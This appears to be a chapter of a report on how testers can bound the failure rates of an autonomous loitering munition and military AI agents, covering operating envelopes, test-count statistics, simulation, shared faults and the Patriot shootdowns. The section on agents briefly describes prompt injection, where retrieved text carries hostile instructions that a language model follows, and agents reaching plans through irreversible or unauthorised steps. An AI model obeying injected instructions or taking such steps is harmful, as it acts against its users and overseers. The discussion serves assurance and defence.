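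The same paper shows that a model's accuracy can vary widely across inputs that look like one group. An off-the-shelf classifier identified military vehicles in three public videos from Ukraine with 81%, 45% and 88% accuracy. Someone who treated "vehicles filmed in Ukraine" as a single group and sampled only the first video would have badly overestimated the accuracy on the second. The researchers link the differences to video quality. The sample was only 289 images and the classifier had not been trained for this task, so the spread between the scores is more informative than the scores themselves.

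An enemy makes this problem worse by choosing the situation. A rare combination that fools the classifier would normally do little harm, but an enemy who finds it can make it common. The enemy largely controls four of the factors in the table, which gives it 4⁴ = 256 options for its own vehicles in any given light and weather. It needs only one that fools the classifier, and a set of 112 tests can include at most 112 of them.

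Camouflage is the obvious example. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. The detector's score for finding vehicles and naming them correctly fell from 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Adding computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. For one specialised type of camouflage, the generated pictures did not help until the researchers had tuned the image generator on real examples. Developers can therefore recover some of the loss, but only if they know what the enemy's camouflage looks like.

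These figures do not directly measure civilian harm. The test used 303 close-up photographs from the web, and the main difficulty was telling similar military vehicles apart. For a munition, mistaking one tank for another would matter much less than mistaking a tractor for a tank. The experiment does show that a score measured before the enemy adapts can greatly overstate performance afterwards.

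### Declaring an operating envelope

Nobody can list every situation, but developers can declare an operating envelope, the set of situations in which people may use the system, and test the system there. The idea comes from automated driving, where engineers call it the operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes the surroundings a vehicle navigates from the smaller part in which its engineers designed it to operate safely. For example, a carmaker might declare dry motorways in daylight and make no claim about snow.

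The idea is now spreading. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to AI systems in general, and argues that most audits of algorithms examine general properties without considering where the system will operate. The British armed forces already use a version of it. The UK MoD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* treats dependability as a property of a system in a given context, including the task, the environment and the part people play. According to *Implementing dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the rules require systems to perform reliably within their operational design domain.

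For the munition, the envelope might allow only midday and low sun, clear weather or rain, fields and woods, viewing angles of 30° and 45°, and a camera that is clean or wet. Halving the levels of five factors divides the number of combinations by 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 32,768. Testers still could not fly them all, but they would have a definite space to sample from. Without a defined total, a claim to have covered 90% of situations is meaningless. Richard and colleagues suggest that a declared space could provide that total for command systems too.

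Testers who want to find faults should sample the envelope widely, including rare combinations. For a statistical bound, they need to follow the operational profile and run enough tests (the subject of the next section). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes a probabilistic model of the domain for testing AI systems. Such models seem feasible for rain on motorways, where there are plenty of records, but would be much more speculative for an enemy's use of netting next spring.

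Every claim based on an envelope is a conditional bound that applies only when the system is inside the envelope. Whoever writes the envelope will be tempted to add conditions that improve the test results. Adding "the enemy is not using decoys", for example, would probably lower the measured error rate, but it would also make the system more likely to be outside its envelope, and nobody at the launcher could check whether the enemy was using decoys. A narrow envelope defined by conditions people can check, such as daylight and a map reference, is more useful than a wide one that depends on the enemy's habits.

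### What agents do to the method

The techniques above assume that testers can describe the system well enough in advance to derive tests from the description. Richard and colleagues call this specifiability and divide it into three assumptions. They think agents weaken all three.

One assumption is that behaviour is bounded, so that testers can divide it into classes and judge each class from a sample. The two unit reassignments described earlier show how this fails, because testing the harmless one would not reveal the problem with the one that leaves the main attack unscreened. Testers could split the class by the unit's role and the time until the attack, but that only deals with the case they have thought of. Commanders know which units they have and which data feeds the agent can read, but nobody has a list of the reassignments an agent could build from them.

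The paper proposes defining the limits of the agent's authority. A rule such as "never propose moving a screening unit within six hours of an attack" would exclude the dangerous reassignment without anyone having to list the other possible reassignments, although someone would still have to think of the rule.

The number of action sequences to sample also grows with the length of the task. An agent with ten options at each step has a million possible sequences after six steps, about as many as there are combinations in the munition's table. Some of these sequences reach an acceptable plan through unacceptable steps, such as using the wrong tool or doing something irreversible. A tester who grades only the final plan will miss those steps.

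Testers also assume that they can specify the inputs. Suppose they want to know how bad weather affects the agent that chooses which sensors to query to track the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. If the agent responds to the weather by consulting different sources, the result mixes the effects of the weather and the new sources, which the testers cannot easily separate. Text that the agent retrieves can also contain hostile instructions, which a language model may follow as if they came from its user. Checking that the text has the right format does not rule this out.

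The remaining assumption is that the system's connections are fixed. Testers can certify an agent with a particular set of databases, tools and partner systems, but the agent may gain new ones after deployment. In the paper's coalition scenario, another country's system joins the network with its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The certified inventory is then out of date, and so is the boundary that determined which country was accountable for what.

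Richard and colleagues think testers can still support some narrower claims, including that an agent deserves trust in a limited role and context. The role might be to give advice, draft plans or coordinate units, under stated assumptions. Declaring these limits partly makes up for being unable to list every situation. For example, an authority can freeze the list of tools and data sources, but not what the sources will contain. Freezing the list can also stop a coalition agent from accepting a new member's data, which would make it much less useful.

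The paper gives two reasons why the method may not transfer well from driving. Road types, weather and speeds are fairly easy to state in advance, but a command system operates in a contested space that is harder to describe that way. Command systems also face adversaries more than cars do. These limits probably matter less for an agent that tracks spare parts than for one that proposes strikes, because the enemy has less influence over what counts as a good answer about spare parts. Nobody has yet shown how large a role an envelope can support.

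### Who keeps the system inside its envelope

Testing a system inside an envelope is of little use if it can drift out unnoticed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), whose scope includes AI agents that control robots, states that operating outside the declared domain invalidates all the guarantees that depend on it. It uses a monitor to block plans that would leave the domain and to trigger a safe fallback if the system leaves anyway. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says a bank's agent should itself recognise when a request lies outside its assessed domain, and then halt, refuse or escalate.

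Both proposals require something to detect the exit, and a classifier's own output is a poor detector. The network in Shaya's experiment could output only 40 labels, none of them "unknown", so it gave an unfamiliar view the name of a familiar vehicle. Shaya suggests a simple check by separate software, which would compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angles in the training data and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The munition has no analyst, but it could hold its attack in that case.

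A check like this works for conditions that an instrument can read. The munition's software could monitor angle, distance and perhaps the state of the camera, while the launch crew could check the light, the forecast and the map. Neither can reliably tell whether the enemy has changed its camouflage since the last test or whether families have moved into the wood. Reconnaissance helps, but it goes out of date. An exit is also harder to handle for a munition than for a car, which can usually pull over. A munition that finds itself over a town has to fly on without attacking until it runs out of fuel or crashes somewhere. (How far software can enforce such limits during a mission is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

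The people using an agent may not know that anything has changed. A staff officer cannot tell from a plan that the agent drew on a database someone connected last week. Whoever controls the connections would need to notice the change and have the authority to suspend the agent until testers had looked at it again. UK MoD policy makes named "risk owners" responsible for judging, throughout a system's life, whether the evidence is adequate, but they may be far from the launcher or the planning cell. An envelope therefore has to specify, for each condition, who checks it, how often, and what they must do when it no longer holds.

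## How much testing a limit on the failure rate requires

After declaring an envelope for the munition, testers have to decide how many test missions to fly inside it. The number depends on the failure rate they want to claim, and the calculation is short for moderate claims.

### The zero-failure rule

Count a mission as a failure if the munition attacks a civilian object by mistake, and let p be the probability of that on any one mission. If missions are independent, the chance that all n of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A munition that fails once in 100 missions still has a 37% chance of completing 100 without a failure, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence against it. Testers who want confidence c have to continue until a munition with failure probability p would have had at most a 1 − c chance of such a record:

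(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c, which gives n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

If testers decide beforehand to tolerate one failure, they use the probability of seeing none or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − c.

At 95% confidence, the two formulas give these numbers of tests:

| Limit on the failure probability | Tests needed with no failure | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
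| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

A limit ten times lower requires about ten times as many tests, and allowing one failure adds nearly 60%. The right-hand column is valid only if the testers chose it in advance. Suppose they plan for 2,995 missions without a failure, see one failure, and then extend the series to 4,742. This gives the munition two chances to pass, so one with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If they repair the software after the failure, they have a new system and should start again from zero.

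Good systems can also fail the test. A munition with a failure probability of 0.0001, a tenth of the allowed limit, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 missions. Testers should therefore define what counts as a failure before the test begins, when nobody has a reason to explain one away.

Running 2,995 test flights takes three weeks at one flight every ten minutes, day and night. A military could do that for an important weapon. Testing the classifier on recorded images would be much faster, but it measures failures per vehicle instead of per mission. If each munition passes 20 civilian vehicles, a limit of 1 in 1,000 missions means a limit of about 1 in 20,000 vehicles, and testers need images of nearly 60,000 vehicles.

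### A campaign of 1,000 launches

Suppose the munition completes all 2,995 missions without a failure, and the authority accepts a limit of 0.001 on wrongful attacks. The campaign will launch 1,000 munitions. If the true rate is at the limit, the authority should expect one wrongful attack, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

(This treats each mistake as separate. A fault shared by the whole fleet could make mistakes arrive together, which the next section takes up.)

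An authority that wants the chance of any wrongful attack in the campaign to be below 5% needs a failure probability of about 1 in 19,500 per mission. To show that with 95% confidence, testers need 58,404 missions without a failure, or more than 13 months of flying at the same pace. Almost regardless of the campaign's size, this level of assurance requires roughly 58 failure-free tests for each planned use.

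### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Some industries need far lower rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

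Butler and Finelli looked at two ways around this problem. One is to find and repair faults, then extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input to less than 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

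The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But versions don't fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and far more of their errors coincided than independence would predict. Showing that coincident errors are rare enough would take as much testing as showing that the whole system fails rarely enough.

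Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, treating the failure rate as something an assessor holds beliefs about and revises as evidence arrives. They showed that if an assessor starts with no information and sees software run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

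t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance that the software will run for the same length of time again without failure is therefore only 50%. An assessor must observe a billion hours of failure-free operation before concluding that the software is more likely than not to survive another billion.

In their data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures before the others, so each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

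These arguments do not rule out a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the munition's wrongful attacks. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from the system's own faults. The arguments matter more for software whose single failure could be catastrophic, such as software for arming nuclear warheads, which Butler and Finelli list among life-critical uses.

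They also found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They thought this exception irrelevant to flight control, but a targeting classifier seems closer to this case, since a computer can label a stored image in a fraction of a second. The supply of fresh, realistic and correctly labelled images then limits testing.

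In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging each result then mattered more. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

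### Combining tests with prior evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have verified a simple safety component or watched similar systems in use. Ordinary Bayesian inference can include this knowledge, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when tests show no failures, the result depends heavily on the parts of the prior chosen without evidence.

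*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal". The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement gives the least favourable answer.

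If the tests show no failures, the least favourable prior is simple. All the belief in a good system sits exactly at the design goal g, and all the doubt sits just above the limit p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. With prior confidence θ in the goal, the confidence in the limit after n clean tests is at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least that safe, the zero-failure rule requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Assessors need only 69 million miles if they are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, but 476 million if they are 10% confident.

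For the munition, suppose the design goal is 1 wrongful attack in 10,000 missions and the limit is 1 in 1,000. An assessor who is 90% confident before testing that the munition meets the goal needs 830 missions without a wrongful attack to reach 95% confidence, instead of the 2,995 required by the zero-failure rule. An assessor who starts at 10% needs 5,710. The zero-failure rule's "95% confidence" describes how often the test procedure would mislead people, while the Bayesian figure is a degree of belief about this particular munition.

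The reduction in testing depends on the prior confidence, which the assessor must be able to defend. Zhao and colleagues think this confidence could come from safety components that are simple enough to verify and do not rely on machine learning. Software that keeps the munition inside its square might qualify, but it would not justify much confidence that the classifier can tell a tractor from a tank. The method also cannot support a limit below the design goal without separate evidence for that lower limit, however many failure-free tests follow.

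A failure can greatly increase the amount of testing required. In another of their examples, with one fatality, the conservative method required 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian analysis that started by treating every failure rate as equally likely.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the probability that software will run without failure in future. A commander about to launch 1,000 munitions would probably find this more useful than a failure rate.

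### What these calculations assume

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Suppose testers fly about 100 missions a day for 30 days over the same range, and whether the classifier fails depends entirely on that day's light and weather. The 2,995 missions then amount to about 30 tests, which support a limit of 9.5%, not 0.1%. Repeated runs of an agent can also depend on one another, as a later section explains.

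Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the conservative method to allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. They found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, more tests without a failure can eventually lower that confidence, because a very long failure-free run can become easier to explain by a lucky stretch of easy conditions than by reliable software.

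The system must also stay the same. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles the car that has driven 69 million would need to support the same claim after moving to another city or getting new software. If assessors are 99% confident that the car will be no more dangerous after the change, it needs about 19 million more. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the original test, because being fairly sure that a new version is no worse is weaker evidence than being 90% sure that the design meets a demanding goal. A programme that retrains the munition's classifier every few weeks may never finish a test of this size on any one version.

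Testers must be able to tell success from failure. If reviewers recognise only half of the wrongful attacks, chosen at random, 2,995 apparently clean missions support a limit of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. If they consistently overlook one kind of mistake, the tests put no limit on how often it happens. On a range, testers know which vehicle is which. Combat records are much less reliable, because it may be impossible to inspect the wreck.

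Another difficulty is that testers can't observe what a prevented action would have caused. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can stop a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, that doesn't show braking was necessary, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Similarly, when an officer rejects a recommended target, no strike takes place that could show whether the recommendation was sound.

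The same study, from August 2026, examined records that count the monitor's failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. While the monitor made no errors, assessors needed the same number of tests with or without that detail. After one error, the numbers differed greatly. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct classifications before it failed. An assessor who took the type of error into account needed about 10 trillion more correct ones to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor who did not know the type seemed to need only about a thousandth as many.

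With weaker prior evidence, the assessor who knew the type could never regain that confidence. A sceptic may suppose that a good monitor would almost never raise a false alarm. One false alarm is then such strong evidence against the monitor being good that no later successes can outweigh it. Someone whose records show only "one error", without its type, cannot draw this conclusion and will be too optimistic, even when using a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of error types that fits the records and reporting the worst result.

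Attacking a tractor and ignoring a tank are both errors for the munition, but only the first endangers civilians directly. A log that counts them together is therefore a poor basis for a limit on wrongful attacks. The study's numbers are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad did not convert them into accident rates. They also assumed that whoever checked the classifications made no mistakes.

Finally, the tests must follow the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. With the actual mix in Germany, about four cats to every three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers could have calculated that figure by reweighting their results for cats and dogs, but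 only if they knew the mix.

### Rare-event simulation

Simulators let testers run more missions than they could fly, but random sampling can still miss rare failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a commercial self-driving truck's planning software in a simulated scene where another vehicle cuts in front of the truck. The researchers added random errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 ordinary runs, which by the zero-failure rule supports a limit of about 0.15% on the crash rate for this scene.

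The researchers then used two methods that learn which position errors lead to crashes. One trains a model to generate varied sets of dangerous errors, and it produced nine crashes in 300 runs. The researchers judged that braking could not have prevented four of them and that the planner was at fault in the other five. The other method rewards a learning program for causing crashes with errors that are as likely as possible. It caused a crash in 94.6% of 300 runs but tended to repeat the same kind of crash.

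Neither percentage is a failure rate for the truck, because the methods were designed to find failures. Importance sampling can make it possible to estimate the failure rate from such a search. Testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in reality, then weight each failure by its real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

Suppose the munition's classifier struggles with tractors under netting at dusk, which one mission in 10,000 will encounter. Testers put that situation in half of 1,000 simulated missions, and 50 of those 500 end in a wrongful attack. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated contribution to the failure rate is

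50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001.

In ordinary simulation, testers would need 100,000 missions to expect even one such failure.

The saving depends on knowing that the situation arises in one mission in 10,000. If it actually arises in one in 100, the estimate is 100 times too low, and running more simulations will not correct it. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that realistic tests of autonomous systems rarely have the probability model that classical importance sampling needs. Warner and colleagues assumed a distribution for the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them. The distribution was meant to represent the worst sensor that would still meet the specification, and they argued that a better sensor should be at least as safe.

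The search can also miss a class of failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce rare outputs such as harmful text, warns that the weights can become extremely large if the search neglects failures that are fairly likely in reality. The estimate then becomes unstable or collapses, even though the search finds many other failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples. Such a guarantee can limit sampling error, but not the error from a simulator that renders netting poorly or makes the enemy too predictable.

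Simulation is therefore more convincing for finding faults than for showing that they are rare. If testers can reproduce a simulated failure on a test range, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters much.

### The profile of a war not yet fought

Carmakers can use traffic records to estimate how often a car will encounter each situation (its operational profile), but the munition's testers have to estimate this for a war that may never happen, at an unknown place and time of year.

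The estimate of how often each situation will occur can affect the predicted failure rate more than the software does. Suppose a mission over working tractors ends in a wrongful attack 1 time in 100, and any other mission 1 time in 10,000. If 1% of missions are over working tractors, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 5,000. If the war begins at harvest time and that share rises to 30%, the same munition fails about 1 time in 330.

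Evidence from earlier wars helps only if the next one is similar. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another, because nobody knew how to measure how demanding an environment is. A later method from Zhao and colleagues can apply some evidence to a new environment, but the assessor has to supply a probability that the new environment is no worse. A probability of 99%, or even 80%, would be hard to justify for a future battlefield.

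Testers can avoid guessing the mix by showing that the limit holds in each condition separately. The overall failure rate is an average of the rates in each condition, so it can't exceed the highest of them. But this takes many more tests. With ten broad conditions and a limit of 0.001, testers need 99.5% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in all ten. That means 5,296 missions without a failure per condition, or 52,960 in total. For the 32,768 combinations in the narrowed envelope described earlier, even 2,995 missions each would come to 98 million. Testers still have to sample the details within each condition in realistic proportions, and the tests establish no limit for a condition that nobody listed.

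The enemy can also deliberately shift the profile by creating more of the situations in which the munition tends to fail. The first weeks of fighting would give testers a sample of real situations, but by then people in the search area would already have faced the risk that the tests were supposed to limit, and the enemy could be changing the mix of situations again.

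## How much harm one failure can do

In a failure rate, an attack on an empty lorry and an attack on a full bus each count as one failure. The rate also doesn't show whether failures will be spread over several months or happen by the hundred in one afternoon. A fielding authority therefore has to ask separately how much harm a failure could do before somebody stops it.

### Damage potential

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Scharre (2016) defines damage potential as the damage a failing autonomous system could do before a human operator can take corrective action. It depends on the warhead, the surroundings, the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition, the distance the weapon can travel, and the time people need to notice the failure and respond. Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in operation, because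 a flaw in one is likely to be in every copy.

He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars and could all use the same sensor and software. Suppose the software starts to mistake civilian or friendly objects for enemy radars:

| Weapon | How it attacks | What one faulty weapon could hit |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | An operator fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | One wrong object, within the sensor's narrow view |
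| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area for over two and a half hours | One wrong object, anywhere in that area |
| Hypothetical drone with human approval | It searches widely, and a person approves each target | One wrong object per approval |
| Hypothetical drone without approval | It searches widely and attacks unaided | As many wrong objects as it has missiles |

The software's error rate could be the same in all four rows. Scharre accepts that a person who approves targets may not prevent the first mistake, but that person can withhold the next approval if they have realised that something is wrong.

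Damage potential is a kind of worst-case bound, and its least reliable input is the time until someone intervenes. Ammunition is easy to count, but estimating that time means guessing how people will react to a failure they haven't seen before.

### One fault in 50 launchers

Suppose a fault makes the imaginary munition's classifier label every vehicle a tank, and nobody realises for two hours. At one launch every five minutes, that is enough time for 24 launches, but a launcher holds only 20. If all 50 launchers share the fault and start together, the number of munitions launched in T minutes is about

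50 × min(20, T/5).

That gives 100 munitions launched after 10 minutes and 300 after half an hour. All 1,000 are launched within 100 minutes, so finding the fault after two hours would be too late to prevent any launches. A radio link to call off munitions in flight would help somewhat. Each munition flies for up to 30 minutes, so at most six from each launcher could still be in the air, and with a fault this bad most of those would already have found something to attack.

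The fault might be very unlikely. Compare a campaign in which each of the 1,000 munitions has its own independent 0.001 chance of a wrongful attack with one in which there is a single 0.001 chance that a shared fault sends every munition astray:

| | Independent mistakes | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
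| Chance of 1,000 | effectively zero | 0.1% |

An authority that looked only at the average would see no difference. One that asked for a low chance of any wrongful attack would prefer the shared fault, and so accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of a massacre.

Real fleets are somewhere in between. If a tenth of each munition's 0.001 chance of failure comes from a shared fault, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 wrongful attacks, though the average number of wrongful attacks barely changes. The authority needs to know how much of the failure rate the munitions have in common, which is much harder to measure than the rate itself. If the fault depends on something that stays the same throughout a campaign, such as a new type of camouflage, 1,000 missions count as only one trial. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need 2,995 campaigns without a failure, each under fresh conditions, to show with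 95% confidence that the chance of failure per campaign is below 0.001.

Militaries could load different classifiers into different launchers. That would probably reduce the overlap in their failures, but Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

### Accidents in complex systems

Some writers argue that accidents of this sort are bound to happen, drawing on Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which Wallach also used. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), applies the theory to autonomous weapons. The theory concerns complex systems, whose parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. These systems are also tightly coupled, meaning there is no slack between the parts,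 so trouble in one passes straight to the next.

The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which Scharre retells. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that showed this. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open, which is 40 minutes longer than the 50 launchers would have taken to empty.

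The argument drawn from such cases is that nobody can test every interaction in a complex system, so some dangerous combinations remain. Tight coupling lets them develop faster than operators can understand them, and given enough use, one will end in disaster. Backup equipment only partly solves this, because one event can disable several backups at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, a tsunami knocked out 12 of 13 backup generators.

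Critics reply that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems for decades with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials and construction. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Scharre doubts that many militaries could apply such standards to all their autonomous weapons, and points out that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. That seems right, but it implies that accidents depend on effort and money, which is a weaker claim than saying they are inevitable.

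An "inevitable" accident may also be very unlikely in any given year. Anything with a constant chance of 1 in 10,000 per year will happen eventually, but it takes about 7,000 years to become more likely than not. The theory gives a fielding authority good reason to plan for failure, but it doesn't provide a number to use in planning. The theory also isn't needed to explain the failure of the imaginary munitions, which fly alone and hardly interact. Their shared fault requires only that somebody copied the software. Normal accidents better describe what can go wrong in a network of radars, computers, headquarters and crews.

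### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, an American air-defence system, is such a network. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, and crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

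On March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.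 If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had trained to fire early and trust the system.

The American inquiry attributed the misidentification to the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the inquiry concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. If so, a limit that relied only on crews obeying the rules would not have saved the Tornado.

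After the loss of the Tornado, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before firing. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later traced to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor found no missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The pilot died. The precaution failed because it depended on a setting that the officer had forgotten or didn't know about.

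*Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports a different official finding, that two batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. Hawley maintains that the crews did what they had been trained to do. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) notes that the inquiry's findings took more than 20 months to come out.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. This limit worked, and no Patriot fired again in that campaign. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the limit also left the troops below with much less protection. Luckily, as Hawley says, no more missiles came.

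### What the Patriot tests had shown

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of two decades of assessments, reports that operational tests before the war had revealed that the system misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully fix this, and the findings were not included in crew training. The Defense Science Board adds that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no test had checked whether they could. The British board thought the crew that hit the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds.

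Patriot's failure rate looked very low per opportunity for a mistake but very high per engagement. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, and there were 60 Patriot units. If every unit could have seen every flight, there were about 2.5 million opportunities for a mistake, and two mistakes would be fewer than one per million. But Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, whereas this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile.

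Scharre argues that differences between people provide some protection against mass failure, since thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. The Patriot record weakens this argument a little, because the crews shared a doctrine and a habit of trusting the computer. Less automated cases also weaken it. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment after the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet in December 2024. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a near miss in the same incident.

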